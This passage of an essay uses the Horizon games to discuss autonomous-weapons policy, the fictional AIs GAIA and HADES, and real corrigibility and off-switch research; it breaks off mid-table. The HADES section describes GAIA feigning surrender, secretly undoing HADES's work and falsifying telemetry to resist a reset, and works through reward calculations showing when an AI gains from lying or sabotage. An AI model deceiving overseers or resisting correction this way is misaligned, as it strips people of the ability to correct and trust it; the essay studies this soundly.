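The US military's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended must break off or ask for further instructions. The operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and the department must be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

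The 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons (those that attack only targets a person has selected) on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if communications failed.

The Chariot line would have had trouble passing a review under these rules. But the directive binds only the American military, so it wouldn't have covered a private buyer like Hartz-Timor. The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the special review of new autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent.

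International law already has a stricter rule for a much simpler weapon. A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves. At least 90 per cent must do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The mines don't need a signal to do this, so a broken radio link wouldn't stop them. A similar timer on every Chariot robot might have ended the Faro Plague before winter was over, although the robots' ability to rebuild each other makes that less certain.

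Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the negotiators to finish their work. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it. The negotiators' mandate runs to the end of 2026, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

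### How much of the swarm is real

Encryption like the swarm's is real, and the story's figure of 50 years to crack it is far too low. A supercomputer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every key in the weaker, 128-bit form of AES, the standard that protects ordinary web traffic. Weapons that choose targets without a person approving each one also exist. So do devices that take control of some small drones by radio, although these exploit weaknesses in particular models and don't work on every machine.

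Armies are building large groups of drones that coordinate with little supervision. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Despite the programme's name, the drones were built in ordinary factories and did not replicate themselves. AI that can copy itself across computers is also in development, or may already exist. Work on robots that fuel themselves with plants produced a furnace and a steam engine, then apparently stopped.

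The black cloud that strips a dolphin to its molecules and the Horus are both fictional. A plant that makes advanced computer chips costs more than ten billion dollars and depends on suppliers in many countries, and nobody knows how to build one into a walking machine.

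## Ted Faro's decisions, from the sale of the swarm to the erased archive

The games never explain the fault that set off the Faro Plague, but they make clear that Ted Faro decided nobody should be able to correct it. Sylens sends Aloy Faro's official biography as she enters the ruins of his headquarters, and Horizon Wiki's *Bio* reproduces the text. Faro was born in Salt Lake City in 2013, studied business in Los Angeles for two years and dropped out in 2033 to found Faro Automated Solutions. After a slow start, the company did well selling robot servants and bodyguards. It grew enormously in the 2040s, when its "green robots" led the effort to repair the climate. It then opened a military branch, and by 2053 it dominated the world market for automated weapons. The biography describes Faro as the first trillionaire and a major voice in politics.

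The press called Ted Faro the man who saved the world. That description leaves out Elisabet Sobeck, the engineer behind the green robots, who became his company's chief scientist at 22. Blizzard Watch's *A look back at Horizon Zero Dawn and Ted Faro* (2022) describes Faro as a financial wizard who had big ideas, hired other people to realise them and took the credit.

### From green robots to weapons

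Faro's business was not struggling when he moved into weapons in 2048. According to the fan-written Villains Wiki, the company was worth over $23 trillion in 2049. By 2055 it had contracts with 353 countries, international bodies and companies, and 61 per cent of the market for automated military machines.

Sobeck resigned in protest and founded her own environmental company, which Faro then harassed with lawsuits. Blizzard Watch suggests that she would have told him the Chariot line was a terrible idea, and that nobody left at Faro's company was brave enough to say so. She might well have, but he had already gone ahead with weapons despite her general objection to them. Faro owned and chaired the company, so an employee who disagreed with him could do little except leave.

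Faro conceived the Chariot line himself, convinced his programmers of the idea and told them to leave out any back door. However terrible the result, this was negligent only if a careful person would have noticed the risk and Faro could reasonably have taken a precaution against it. Precautions were available, such as a stop command with a divided key.

The risk was also well known. In 2044 VAST SILVER, an AI that managed interventions in the climate, escaped from its operators. According to BreezeWiki's *Timeline*, which mirrors a page of the fan wiki, the United States responded by hurriedly passing the Turing Act and setting up an agency to oversee the development and sale of AI. So Faro had seen an AI escape 20 years before the glitch, and a regulator existed that might have stopped him. But the law limited how sentient a machine could be, so a swarm that wasn't sentient could presumably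 have passed, whether or not anyone could switch it off.

The company also encouraged the wars it supplied. In July 2064 it invited two enemies, the Indo-Malay Agricultural Combine and FreshGrounds Coffee Global, to the same meeting. The meeting turned violent, as the company had intended, so that the two would bid against each other for its robots. The company seems to have seen war mainly as demand, which makes Faro's design rule less surprising, since customers in a bidding war want robots that the other side can't hack.

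### Three days in the autumn

When his programmers couldn't patch the Hartz-Timor swarm, Faro called Sobeck and dropped his lawsuits as a peace offering. Accounts differ on how secret the failure was by then. According to Villains Wiki, he wanted a solution before the press found out. According to Blizzard Watch, the media were already reporting that robots were eating people and livestock, and BreezeWiki's *Old Ones* mentions lawsuits from companies that the swarm had harmed. Perhaps the public knew about an accident but not that Faro had no way to stop it.

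The wiki dates the glitch to the last quarter of the year, so Faro lost a month at most before he met Sobeck on 31 October. An attack had the best chance of destroying the swarm during those weeks. By a rough estimate, the swarm doubled every 18 days, so a month would have tripled its size.

Sobeck noticed that Faro seemed more worried about his reputation than about the swarm. He promised to support whatever she recommended, but when she described Zero Dawn to him on 3 November he balked, and his objections had some merit. The plan required the whole world to fight a hopeless war without knowing it was hopeless. Soldiers would abduct the scientists Sobeck needed, and anyone who refused to join would face a choice between permanent detention and euthanasia. In Blizzard Watch's retelling, Faro called the plan almost as monstrous as the robots.

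Sobeck replied that she would tell people what Faro had done. He gave in and paid for the entire project out of his own fortune. The swarm soon carried his name, so the secret was presumably his part in making the robots impossible to stop, rather than his ownership of them.

This scene is uncomfortable because the man who caused the disaster raises the moral objection and the heroine answers with blackmail. Her threat got the project its money within days, but it also kept Faro involved as the funder when he might otherwise have been in prison. On 20 November he began building Thebes, a private bunker where he could outlive everyone else.

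### Operation Enduring Victory

Sobeck and General Herres devised the lie behind Enduring Victory, that Zero Dawn was a superweapon. The case for the lie is that the planners couldn't save anyone outside a few bunkers. If people had known this, many would have gone home to their families, and the robots might have reached the project before GAIA was ready. Even with the lie, time was short. On 15 January 2066 Herres told Sobeck that the last front line, at Wichita in Kansas, had collapsed, and that five Horuses would reach his headquarters in 34 hours. GAIA worked by then, but the Alphas, the scientists in charge of the subordinate functions, still had work to do. On this view, the defenders would soon have died anyway, and every later human exists because they gave up their last months to fight.

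That argument depends on the war having slowed the swarm, which is uncertain because life ended roughly when Sobeck had originally forecast. Enduring Victory could still have worked by keeping the swarm away from a few sites in the American West. But in that case, sending people to die on other continents may have protected nothing and would be hard to justify.

The lie also took away people's choice of how to spend their last months. Someone with a year to live might reasonably prefer to spend it with their children. Censoring soldiers' messages made this worse, because families couldn't even say goodbye honestly.

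One soldier, Lillian Barnett, began to doubt the official story and recorded tapes to broadcast to the public. She called off the broadcast after Sobeck met her and told her the truth. So at least one person was willing to help people who would live centuries later, even though she knew she couldn't be saved. Perhaps enough others would have volunteered, but Barnett learned the truth privately from Sobeck, and agreeing to keep a secret is easier than going to the front for it. The planners couldn't tell the public the truth to test whether enough people would volunteer, because they could never take the announcement back.

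The A.V. Club's *Horizon Zero Dawn and the Morality of Playing God* likens the decision to President Truman's use of the atomic bomb, since in both cases flawed people made a decision fit for a god. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Truman was trying to end a war that people could survive, while Sobeck and Herres deceived their own side about a war that nobody could. The same essay, as published on Endless Mode, describes Zero Dawn as designed to let humanity dwindle out. But the planners had no way to prevent the extinction, and their choice was to lie about it.

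Austin raises a stranger objection, asking whether the deception usurped the robots' own claim to inherit the Earth. This would matter if the swarm had interests of its own, but there is little evidence that it did, and the robots would gain little from inheriting a planet where they would hibernate with nothing left to eat.

Herres also recorded testimony for APOLLO, so the planners apparently meant the new humans to learn at least some of what had happened. Meanwhile, secrecy shielded Zero Dawn from outside scrutiny, including questions about what Faro was getting in return for his funding.

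### Omega clearance

Sometime before June 2065, Faro coerced Hank Shaw, a member of the project, into giving him a secret level of access. According to Horizon Wiki's *Omega Clearance*, it ranked above the Alphas' access and let Faro control the whole system from Thebes.

The project had a good chance to find the access Shaw had built for Faro. Shaw worked on HADES under Travis Tate, who was also head of digital security for all of Zero Dawn. Tate caught him helping Far Zenith, a group preparing to leave Earth on a colony ship called the *Odyssey*, to steal a copy of GAIA. Tate made Shaw send the group a booby-trapped fake, and the project then removed Shaw. The obvious next step was to check everything he had worked on, but neither GAIA nor anyone on the project found the access.

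Far Zenith learned about Omega clearance from an informant, but considered it irrelevant to its plans and evidently didn't warn anyone. Faro was the only person who used it, and none of the people responsible for the system knew it existed.

Faro also argued for an open safeguard, a kill switch for GAIA. He and Sobeck quarrelled over it on 5 June 2065. She didn't think he was fit to advise on the subject, but GAIA agreed with him, and Sobeck installed what became the master override. BreezeWiki's *Ted Faro* calls this his most redeeming act and a lesson learned from the swarm. By the wiki's dates, though, he already had Omega clearance. He may have sincerely wanted a switch that others could use if he was dead or out of contact. He may also have liked that the debate drew attention away from his clearance.

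The Chariot swarm had no override, while Zero Dawn had two. The master override was a physical device in the control room of GAIA Prime, the system's main facility, and the project's leader had argued about it before installing it. Omega clearance worked from a distance, and Faro could use it without anyone's agreement. In *questions about the plot (spoilery)*, the player snuggleform (2021) asked what really separates GAIA from the swarm, since both are AIs with enormous autonomy. One answer is that people could still command GAIA. That is normally a reason to trust a machine more, but here it made GAIA's safety depend on Faro.

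### 2 February 2066

Faro's behaviour had worried Sobeck for months. In an October 2065 journal entry, she described him fidgeting and unable to look her in the eye. After he and the Alphas had sealed themselves into their separate bunkers, he kept demanding technical updates, and she dealt with him so that the others could work. When she died in January, he started writing to Margo Shĕn, another of the scientists. Shĕn mentioned it to Charles Ronson, who led the work on restoring animals. Ronson told her that they just needed to keep Faro happy, as Sobeck had done, according to Horizon Wiki's *Charles Ronson*.

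On 2 February Faro locked the Alphas out of the system and appeared to them as a hologram. He said he couldn't stop thinking about the innocent people who would be born from Zero Dawn. He called them the cure, and the old world's knowledge a disease that nobody should pass on to them. He had already erased APOLLO. While the Alphas shouted at him, he apologised, said "sometimes, to protect innocents, innocents have to die", and let the air out of the room. According to Screen Rant, Faro was in the same facility, but according to the wiki he was safe in Thebes and killed them remotely.

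Samina Ebadji, who ran APOLLO, had her team collect millions of entries in several languages for the archive and turn them into lessons that children could play like games. According to Horizon Wiki, she stored the data as DNA inside synthetic fossils so that it would last at least a thousand years. She also recorded a welcome for the pupils' first day of school. The first new humans never entered the classrooms, and they left their underground home with only a nursery education.

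Ebadji had protected the archive against decay but not against someone with permission to delete it. It is hard to see how a remote command could erase DNA in a fossil, and the writers may not have worried about it. One copy locked away and disconnected from the system would have survived Faro's deletion.

Faro's purge also destroyed nearly every backup of GAIA, which he hadn't intended. This made GAIA much harder to restore after it blew itself up in 3020. The surviving backup was at a site called LATOPOLIS, and Faro had at first resisted paying for it.

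A copy of APOLLO survived off the planet. In January 2065 the project had given Far Zenith the right to an early copy in exchange for artificial wombs, a deal Sobeck disliked. In the message reproduced in Horizon Wiki's *Odyssey Has Failed*, she tells her colleagues that Far Zenith's ship, the Odyssey, has exploded with its copy on board. Far Zenith had faked the explosion. If Faro had believed this report, he would have thought in February that he was erasing the last copies.

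Faro's erasure of APOLLO was tampering, even though he had paid for the system. The Alphas were its rightful operators, and he used access they hadn't granted to destroy data they wanted to keep. APOLLO's goal was fine, and it had no known faults.

### Harmful knowledge or hidden guilt?

Faro's stated reason for erasing the archive is somewhat credible. He had watched technology kill everything, and his spiritual adviser in Thebes, Grigori Fasbach, had suggested that the universe was now free of "techno-nihilism". He might honestly have decided that people who couldn't build robots couldn't build a swarm. He also erased far more than the evidence against himself, including medicine, farming and poetry, which didn't incriminate anyone.

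The archive would have taught every child on Earth who had caused the extinction, and Faro had cared about his reputation throughout. His conduct in Thebes, revealed in the sequel, makes it harder to believe that he erased the archive so the new humans could start without the old world's influence. When Fasbach found the files on the sabotage, Faro killed him. Faro also had a doctor try to make him immortal, and hoped that the new humans would find him and let him guide them, which is hard to reconcile with wanting them to start afresh. TV Tropes' *Theodor "Ted" Faro* describes the purge as an attempt to hide his failures that accomplished nothing but needless death and division.

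Faro probably at least partly believed his own excuse that knowledge caused the disaster. The theory consoled him, and it also made him seem less to blame, even though he had forbidden the back door.

In Thebes, Faro also had the doctor secretly implant an "off-switch" in the other residents that could kill them and make it look like heart failure. He had refused to put an off-switch in his robots. He seems to have cared less about whether things could be controlled than about being the one in control, which would also explain why he preferred hidden access to access he shared with the Alphas.

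Faro's plan to protect his name worked on one tribe, the Quen, who come from across the Pacific. Their old devices can only read records up to the 2050s, so they revere the Faro of the official biography and remember Sobeck as his assistant. Erasing the APOLLO archive was less effective at protecting the innocent, as the Carja still practiced slave raids and mass human sacrifice without it. Sylens points out that Faro never saw the killing in their arena. Nobody in the new world built another swarm, but some people were persuaded to dig up the old one because they took HADES for a god.

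### One man or everyone who let him?

Players tend to blame Faro personally, and some run a subreddit devoted to hating him. Blizzard Watch calls him the game's real villain and traces everything from the extinction to the tribes' ignorance back to him.

Among academic critics, Bosman and van Wieringen see capitalism as the game's main target. They also connect Faro's name to "Pharaoh", whose chariots in the Bible give Egypt a great military advantage until they stick in the mud of the seabed and his army drowns. Condis argues in *Sorry, Wrong Apocalypse* that Sobeck's green robots treated only the symptoms of a society that turned every invention into a source of profit, and that as long as that society lasted, somebody would inevitably make the robots into weapons.

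Much in the setting supports her view. A Supreme Court ruling had let companies hold political office through proxy candidates. In 2062 the corporation Hartz, with American backing, took the Bahamas from a rival in a war between robots. Governments had dismissed their human soldiers, so they depended on firms like Faro's for defence. Buyers were also partly to blame, since any large customer could have refused a weapon without an emergency stop, and a government could have banned it.

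"Inevitable" is still too strong. Faro's competitors held 39 per cent of the market in 2055, and nothing suggests any of them sold a self-replicating swarm that its maker couldn't stop. The profit motive explains why somebody would build war robots, and perhaps why buyers liked strong encryption, but Faro himself decided to leave out every form of emergency access.

An ordinary, somewhat greedy executive in Faro's place would probably have gone into weapons too, and might have accepted a similar design if customers demanded it and no regulator objected. Faro's character alone therefore doesn't explain the extinction, because negligence by many people made the swarm possible. But it is hard to imagine the same executive secretly taking control of Zero Dawn, erasing human knowledge and suffocating the scientists. Faro himself sabotaged APOLLO, helped by a security team's failure to check Shaw's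 work.

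## GAIA, a caretaker given feelings and nine specialised programs

Ted Faro's murder of the Alphas left GAIA unsupervised sooner than the project had planned. Elisabet Sobeck had always expected GAIA to work alone for most of its existence. Blizzard Watch points out that Zero Dawn's programs had to run flawlessly without human help because no humans would be alive to provide it.

The isolation was meant to be temporary. The Alphas would have watched over the system until they died, and graduates of APOLLO's schools would later have helped to run it. According to the chronology on BreezeWiki, people were to repopulate the world from 2381 at the earliest, 315 years after the extinction. By erasing APOLLO, Faro also deprived GAIA of its future supervisors. GAIA ran unsupervised for 954 years, until it destroyed itself in 3020.

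After the Alphas died, nobody was left to command GAIA, just as nobody could command the swarm. For nine centuries, the essential difference between the two was what GAIA wanted.

### Rebuilding a dead planet

GAIA had to stop the robots before it could repair anything. MINERVA, the subordinate function for codebreaking, worked out the swarm's deactivation codes, and machines from HEPHAESTUS built towers to broadcast them. The only known tower is the Spire at Meridian, but the project's introductory hologram shows the signal spreading from five places around the world, according to Horizon Wiki's *MINERVA*.

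The towers are a weak point in the plot. Sobeck died closing a faulty port at GAIA Prime, because a gap of more than two millimetres would have leaked energy that the robots could detect. GAIA's machines later built enormous towers in the open while the same robots hibernated outside. Perhaps the robots no longer had enough power to keep watch, but no known record explains why the building work didn't wake them.

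After the swarm was shut down, AETHER cleaned the air and POSEIDON cleaned the water. DEMETER restored plants, ARTEMIS restored animals, and ELEUTHIA grew humans from frozen embryos. *ARTEMIS status*, a message from Charles Ronson to Sobeck on Horizon Wiki, describes his bargaining with frozen zoos for their samples. He planned to begin with microorganisms, insects, rabbits, hawks, foxes and wolves. Thousands of other species would have to wait until the new humans could take responsibility for them. Without APOLLO, nobody trained those humans, which helps explain why so many large animals are missing from Aloy's world.

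GAIA needed four attempts to grow a working biosphere. HADES wiped out the failed ones in 2154, 2161 and 2168. The second and third attempts lasted no more than seven years each, so they probably got no further than microbes and simple plants.

The dates for humans don't match the plan. One underground nursery, ELEUTHIA-9, released its inhabitants on 16 March 2326 because it had run out of food. They were teenagers, so ELEUTHIA must have started growing them by about 2313, half a century before the planned date of 2363. The planners hadn't expected the surface to support life until 2361. Either they had left a generous margin for failed attempts, or the game's writers lost track of the dates. Breaking the codes early can't explain the head start, because the successful attempt began only after the reset of 2168, when the century planned for codebreaking was already over.

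### Dating the shutdown

Accounts of when the swarm shut down differ by centuries. Horizon Wiki's *GAIA* dates it to around 2116, about 50 years after GAIA began work, and BreezeWiki's chronology gives 2116 to 2126. But Horizon Wiki's page on the subordinate functions places it "hundreds of years" after the plague. Blizzard Watch's *All of the AIs in Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West* (2022) refers to decades of codebreaking in its introduction but hundreds of years in its entry on MINERVA.

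If the reset dates are right, the robots can't have been shut down hundreds of years after the extinction. Terraforming couldn't begin until they were off, and HADES wiped out the first failed biosphere in 2154, so the shutdown must have come less than 88 years after the extinction. If the first attempt took about seven years, like the next two, the shutdown came no later than about 2147.

The year 2116 is plausible but much less certain. Someone may have reached it by adding 50 years, the estimate for cracking a single code set, to 2066.

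### One mind in nine parts

Sobeck's team built the subordinate functions as extensions of GAIA's mind, not as AIs, according to Horizon Wiki. A backup of GAIA contains only a "root kernel", which needs subordinate functions before it can develop into a full mind.

The advantage of this design was that Sobeck had to get only one set of values right. DEMETER needed to know only how to grow plants, because GAIA could decide how many to grow and when to stop. The disadvantage was that a function cut off from GAIA would still have its task but no longer have her judgement about how far to take it.

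In the sequel, a restored GAIA sends Aloy a list of the functions, which Horizon Wiki's *The Subordinate Functions* reproduces. The list gives each function a "heuristic processing density". It doesn't define the term, which appears to mean a share of the whole system's processing.

| Function | Task | Lead scientist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | Generate and broadcast the swarm's deactivation codes | Ayomide Okilo | 17.2% |
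| HEPHAESTUS | Design, build and maintain the terraforming machines and their factories | Margo Shĕn | 39.4% |
| AETHER | Detoxify and stabilise the atmosphere | Anders Larsen | 6.8% |
| POSEIDON | Detoxify the oceans and other water | Catalina Garcia Fernandez | 7.7% |
| DEMETER | Repair the environment and restore plants | Tanaka Naoto | 8.3% |
| ARTEMIS | Restore animals | Charles Ronson | 7.4% |
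| ELEUTHIA | Grow humans from frozen embryos | Patrick Brochard-Klein | 3.6% |
| APOLLO | Educate the new humans | Samina Ebadji | 4.8% |
| HADES | Destroy biospheres that cannot survive | Travis Tate | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 98.4 per cent, and the remainder may belong to the kernel. HEPHAESTUS has by far the largest share, and most of the other functions could do little without its machines. The functions for growing and educating humanity have a combined share of 8.4 per cent.

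These numbers matter to the sequel's plot. The restored GAIA at first has only MINERVA, and warns that if it tried to absorb HEPHAESTUS, HEPHAESTUS would absorb it instead. It asks Aloy to recover AETHER, POSEIDON and DEMETER first. Together with MINERVA, they make up exactly 40 per cent, just above HEPHAESTUS's 39.4, and GAIA would fall short if any one were missing. The writers seem to have worked out this total.

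### Feelings the law forbade

Regulators enforced the Turing Act's limit on sentience with a Turing score; 0.54 was legal and 0.61 was too high. Zero Dawn's designers allowed GAIA to feel far more than the robots that would raise the children. They gave those robots a score of 0.4, enough for slight empathy and a little improvisation without weakening their obedience to fixed rules.

CYAN, an AI that Aloy meets in *The Frozen Wilds*, broke this law before GAIA did. It was built to keep the Yellowstone supervolcano from erupting, and its designer secretly gave it limited emotions because the work required them. CYAN scored 0.61 at one inspection and 0.54 at the next, and the regulators dismissed the first result as a false positive.

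Sources disagree about whether Sobeck gave GAIA feelings on purpose. According to *GAIA*, a page from a fan guide, she defied the law because she thought an AI with such a human task needed emotion, empathy and curiosity. According to the biography in Horizon Wiki's *Elisabet Sobeck*, she hadn't intended the emotions but was extremely happy about them. The same biography later says she realised that GAIA had to be able to care.

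The recorded conversations between Sobeck and GAIA suggest something in between. On 3 February 2065, Sobeck told GAIA that when she was six, she accidentally set fire to a pine tree while playing with an electronics kit. Her mother showed her the remains of the chicks that had burned in it, and Sobeck screamed that she didn't care about them. Her mother held her face and said, in a line Screen Rant quotes, "Being smart will count for nothing if you don't make the world better."

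The child in the story is clever enough to start a fire and doesn't care what burns. Her mother doesn't give her a rule about electronics kits or trees, which would have been easier to follow but covered little. Sobeck may have been trying to pass the lesson on to GAIA. She may also have just wanted company, since she had a habit of talking to it before she slept.

Seven weeks later, on 27 March, GAIA expressed sadness for the first time, over the Quaternary extinction, in which mammoths and many other large animals died out. Sobeck had probably built a machine that could develop feelings, without specifying which ones or when. Her central choice was then to keep those that emerged, because she thought an AI that mourned lost life would be a better guardian of new life.

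### The argument for care

A rulebook for GAIA would have had to cover a huge number of cases. Horizon Wiki mentions trillions of decisions, and even one trillion, spread evenly from 2066 until people left ELEUTHIA-9 in 2326, would be about 120 every second. Sobeck had roughly 14 months to prepare GAIA, and afterwards nobody could add a rule Sobeck had forgotten.

GAIA could hardly have foreseen that people would hunt the terraforming machines with spears. She expected educated adults who would help look after the machines. When the tribes began killing them for parts, GAIA made the machines skittish, so they tended to run away. The hunters could still hunt, and more of the machines presumably survived. GAIA might have got people killed if she had followed a strict rule to protect the machines, or lost the equipment that kept the air breathable if she had followed a strict rule never to resist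 a human.

GAIA did have some fixed rules, including high-level directives that forbade it to communicate directly with the tribes. The reason for the ban isn't known, but it would have done little harm if APOLLO had been there to teach people. Once APOLLO was gone, GAIA was the only one left on Earth who could teach them, yet it kept silent for almost seven centuries while the descendants of its nursery children worked out everything for themselves.

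The ban still had some merit. The tribes would probably have worshipped an all-knowing voice from a mountain as a god, as HADES's cult later worshipped HADES. Silence left people free to run their own affairs, though that freedom extended to sacrificing prisoners.

It is less obvious that good judgement requires feelings. An unemotional planner that valued both people and machines could have thought of making the machines run away. Emotion might add a quick sense that something matters before anyone has worked out why, which is useful when no rule covers the situation. But a kind caretaker can still be bad at the job. GAIA's first three biospheres died even though it cared about them.

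### The case against trusting it

Sobeck had little time to check GAIA's feelings, which had to last for centuries. GAIA moved to GAIA Prime less than ten months after it first felt sad. Sobeck was also a poor judge of its feelings because she was fond of it. An AI that had only learned what she liked to hear could have had much the same conversations with her.

When Sobeck talked with GAIA on 13 January 2066, she was distressed by billions of deaths and afraid that the project would fail. GAIA comforted her and told her the odds favoured life, which turned out to be true. The scene is touching, but an AI that cares about its supervisor has a motive to give her good news, and Sobeck needed an accurate estimate more than comfort.

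After Sobeck died, GAIA asked Patrick Brochard-Klein, the head of ELEUTHIA, whether it should quarantine the processing it was devoting to her loss. He told it not to, because grief was natural. It's reassuring that GAIA asked a person about a possible fault in its own mind, but his answer is less so as engineering advice, since what is natural for a grieving person may not be good for a machine about to run a planet by itself.

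Caring can also lead an AI to resist correction. GAIA readily accepted a kill switch for itself, but it secretly undermined HADES to keep simulated plants alive, according to a technical note on Horizon Wiki. Both actions make sense if GAIA minded the death of living things more than its own. Operators could then easily switch it off, but might struggle to change how it treated whatever it was protecting.

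Another ethical objection is that, if GAIA's feelings were real, Sobeck created someone who could grieve and left her to work alone for centuries. People in the setting had already argued about the treatment of AIs. One group sued for records about VAST SILVER, the escaped climate AI, because the group's lawyer thought that executing a sentient being without due process would be a crime. Sobeck has a strong defence, since every other option ended with a dead planet, but that reasoning would excuse almost anything.

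### What AI developers do now

Real AI developers face a similar choice between judgement and rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. The company generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement because rules can't anticipate every situation, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical views, in case training has given it bad values without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, relies more on a chain of command, in which the company's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

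Both approaches assume that people will be around to spot mistakes and train a better model. Sobeck couldn't assume that, so she needed GAIA's values to be right from the start. The master override was useless while nobody alive could reach it.

### Does GAIA's success prove anything?

GAIA's success is not evidence that giving an AI feelings would make it safe. GAIA succeeded because Guerrilla wanted a game set in a green wilderness with people in it. The design the writers describe would also have allowed a story in which the same AI had the same bedtime conversations and decided that a world without humans was healthier.

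The story can still be used to check whether the idea is coherent, and Sobeck's plan does fairly well because she didn't rely on care alone. GAIA also had fixed directives, a master override and HADES, which could take over when GAIA was too attached to a failing biosphere to give it up. Even someone convinced by GAIA's kindness would have had good reasons to want all three.

Even in the games, feelings alone don't make an AI safe. Nemesis, the AI that sent the extinction signal, came from a failed attempt to store human minds and has the memories and emotions of thousands of people. It grew to loathe its makers and wiped out their colony within hours. AIs in the series generally seem to pursue whatever they were built to do, and GAIA's advantage may have come more from its job, which covered all life, including people, than from its feelings.

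## HADES, the program built to end life, and GAIA's resistance to it

Elisabet Sobeck didn't expect GAIA to restore the biosphere at the first attempt. HADES existed to wipe out life so that GAIA could start again if terraforming led to what Horizon Wiki's *Travis Tate* calls an ecological "dead end". A failed ecosystem can be a worse starting point than bare rock. For example, if one hardy alga took over the oceans and smothered whatever GAIA introduced next, GAIA could spend centuries trying to repair the sea, or it could sterilise the water and start again.

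HADES would take control of GAIA's machines, reverse the terraforming until the planet was lifeless, and then return control to GAIA. It became active only when a biosphere had failed, according to Horizon Wiki's *HADES*.

GAIA was a caretaker that grieved for extinct animals, so it was poorly suited to killing everything on the planet, even to make room for something better. Giving it the task would otherwise have been simpler, since it already ran the machines.

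### Three ways to unseat GAIA

Travis Tate, a former criminal hacker, developed HADES and had it practise hacking copies of GAIA. He ran the tests at LATOPOLIS, a Faro company site that no signal could enter or leave. The isolation was sensible because he was training HADES to overpower GAIA, the most capable AI ever built.

Tate's datapoint on the results, "HADES Protocol", describes two kinds of failure. In one, HADES took control so forcefully that it damaged GAIA's core, which Tate compares to getting a driver's hands off the wheel by breaking the fingers, and sometimes the arms. This counted as a failure because GAIA needed to be able to take control back afterwards and try again.

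Other takeovers were too soft, and in simulation after simulation GAIA only pretended to give up control. When HADES started reversing the terraforming, GAIA quietly undid the reversal. It also falsified the telemetry, the readings that machines send back about their work, so that HADES's operation seemed to be going to plan. "Ain't nothing GAIA wouldn't do to keep life going," Tate wrote in the note on Horizon Wiki. The life GAIA was protecting in these tests consisted of simulated plants.

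The version he settled on first sealed GAIA inside a protective shell of code, then removed it from command. The shell kept GAIA intact, which solved the first problem, and cut it off from the machines, so it no longer mattered whether GAIA had really agreed to the takeover.

Tate presumably caught GAIA cheating because he could see the whole simulated planet and compare it with the reports, which nobody could do on the real Earth. He was also relying on tests of an AI that had already faked its results, so a sceptic could have asked whether GAIA had just found a better way to hide its cheating.

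Later history suggests that it hadn't. HADES took over in 2154, 2161 and 2168, and after each reset GAIA could still build another biosphere. The fourth biosphere lasted. HADES later calls the living world "version five", which fits three resets only if the first version is the biosphere that the Faro Plague destroyed.

Horizon Wiki's accounts leave out who decided that a biosphere had failed. If GAIA did, it could have avoided every reset by reporting that the biosphere was healthy. Giving the decision to HADES would have let a program with 3 per cent of the system's processing overrule the AI that had designed the biosphere.

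### Why a machine resists correction

GAIA lacked corrigibility in Tate's tests. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions for an AI to be corrigible. The AI must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or changes itself.

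GAIA broke the first two conditions in the soft takeovers, though its feelings may not have been the cause. Soares and colleagues explain that a machine that maximises almost anything will usually get more of it by staying in charge. It judges a proposed change by its current goal, so it may resist the change even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. A GAIA without emotions that scored itself on the amount of living matter would have had the same reason to cheat HADES.

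One possible fix is to reward the machine for accepting correction, but the size of the reward is a problem. Suppose GAIA scores 10 for keeping a biosphere running, and an honest report on its condition leads to a reset half the time. A false report cuts that chance to 10 per cent, but the effort of lying lowers the score for a surviving biosphere to 9.

If a reset scores 4, honesty is worth 7 on average and lying is worth 8.5, so GAIA lies. If a reset scores 16, honesty is worth 13, but secretly poisoning its own plants would be worth 15.3 if that raised the chance of a reset to 90 per cent for the same effort. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, a machine has a reason to prevent its shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high.

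If a reset also scores exactly 10, GAIA gains nothing by lying or poisoning. But it also has no preference about whether HADES can act, so it has no reason to repair HADES if something damages it. The designers would also have to know how much reward GAIA expected from each biosphere in order to match it. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all of their requirements.

Tate used HADES to restrain GAIA by force without changing what it wanted, an approach they advise against. They argue that if a toaster design burns the bread, the next step isn't to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil, and HADES is that kind of addition. They think it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever machine may find a way around the restraint. In Tate's defence, he had about a year, nobody had a better design,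 and the restraint worked all three times, although HADES itself eventually escaped.

### When deferring is worth it

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a machine with an incentive to keep its off-switch. In their model, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

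If an action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0, a robot that decides alone can expect at best max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probability. If the robot waits for a person who knows U and chooses rationally, she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is always at least as much, because she can choose differently in each case, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them.

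For example, suppose U is +10 with a chance of 0.8 and −20 with a chance of 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The difference of 4 is the average harm the person prevents.

The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the less it gains from asking. The table keeps the same payoffs and adds an overseer who makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time.

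| Chance that the action is good | Act immediately | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to an overseer who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
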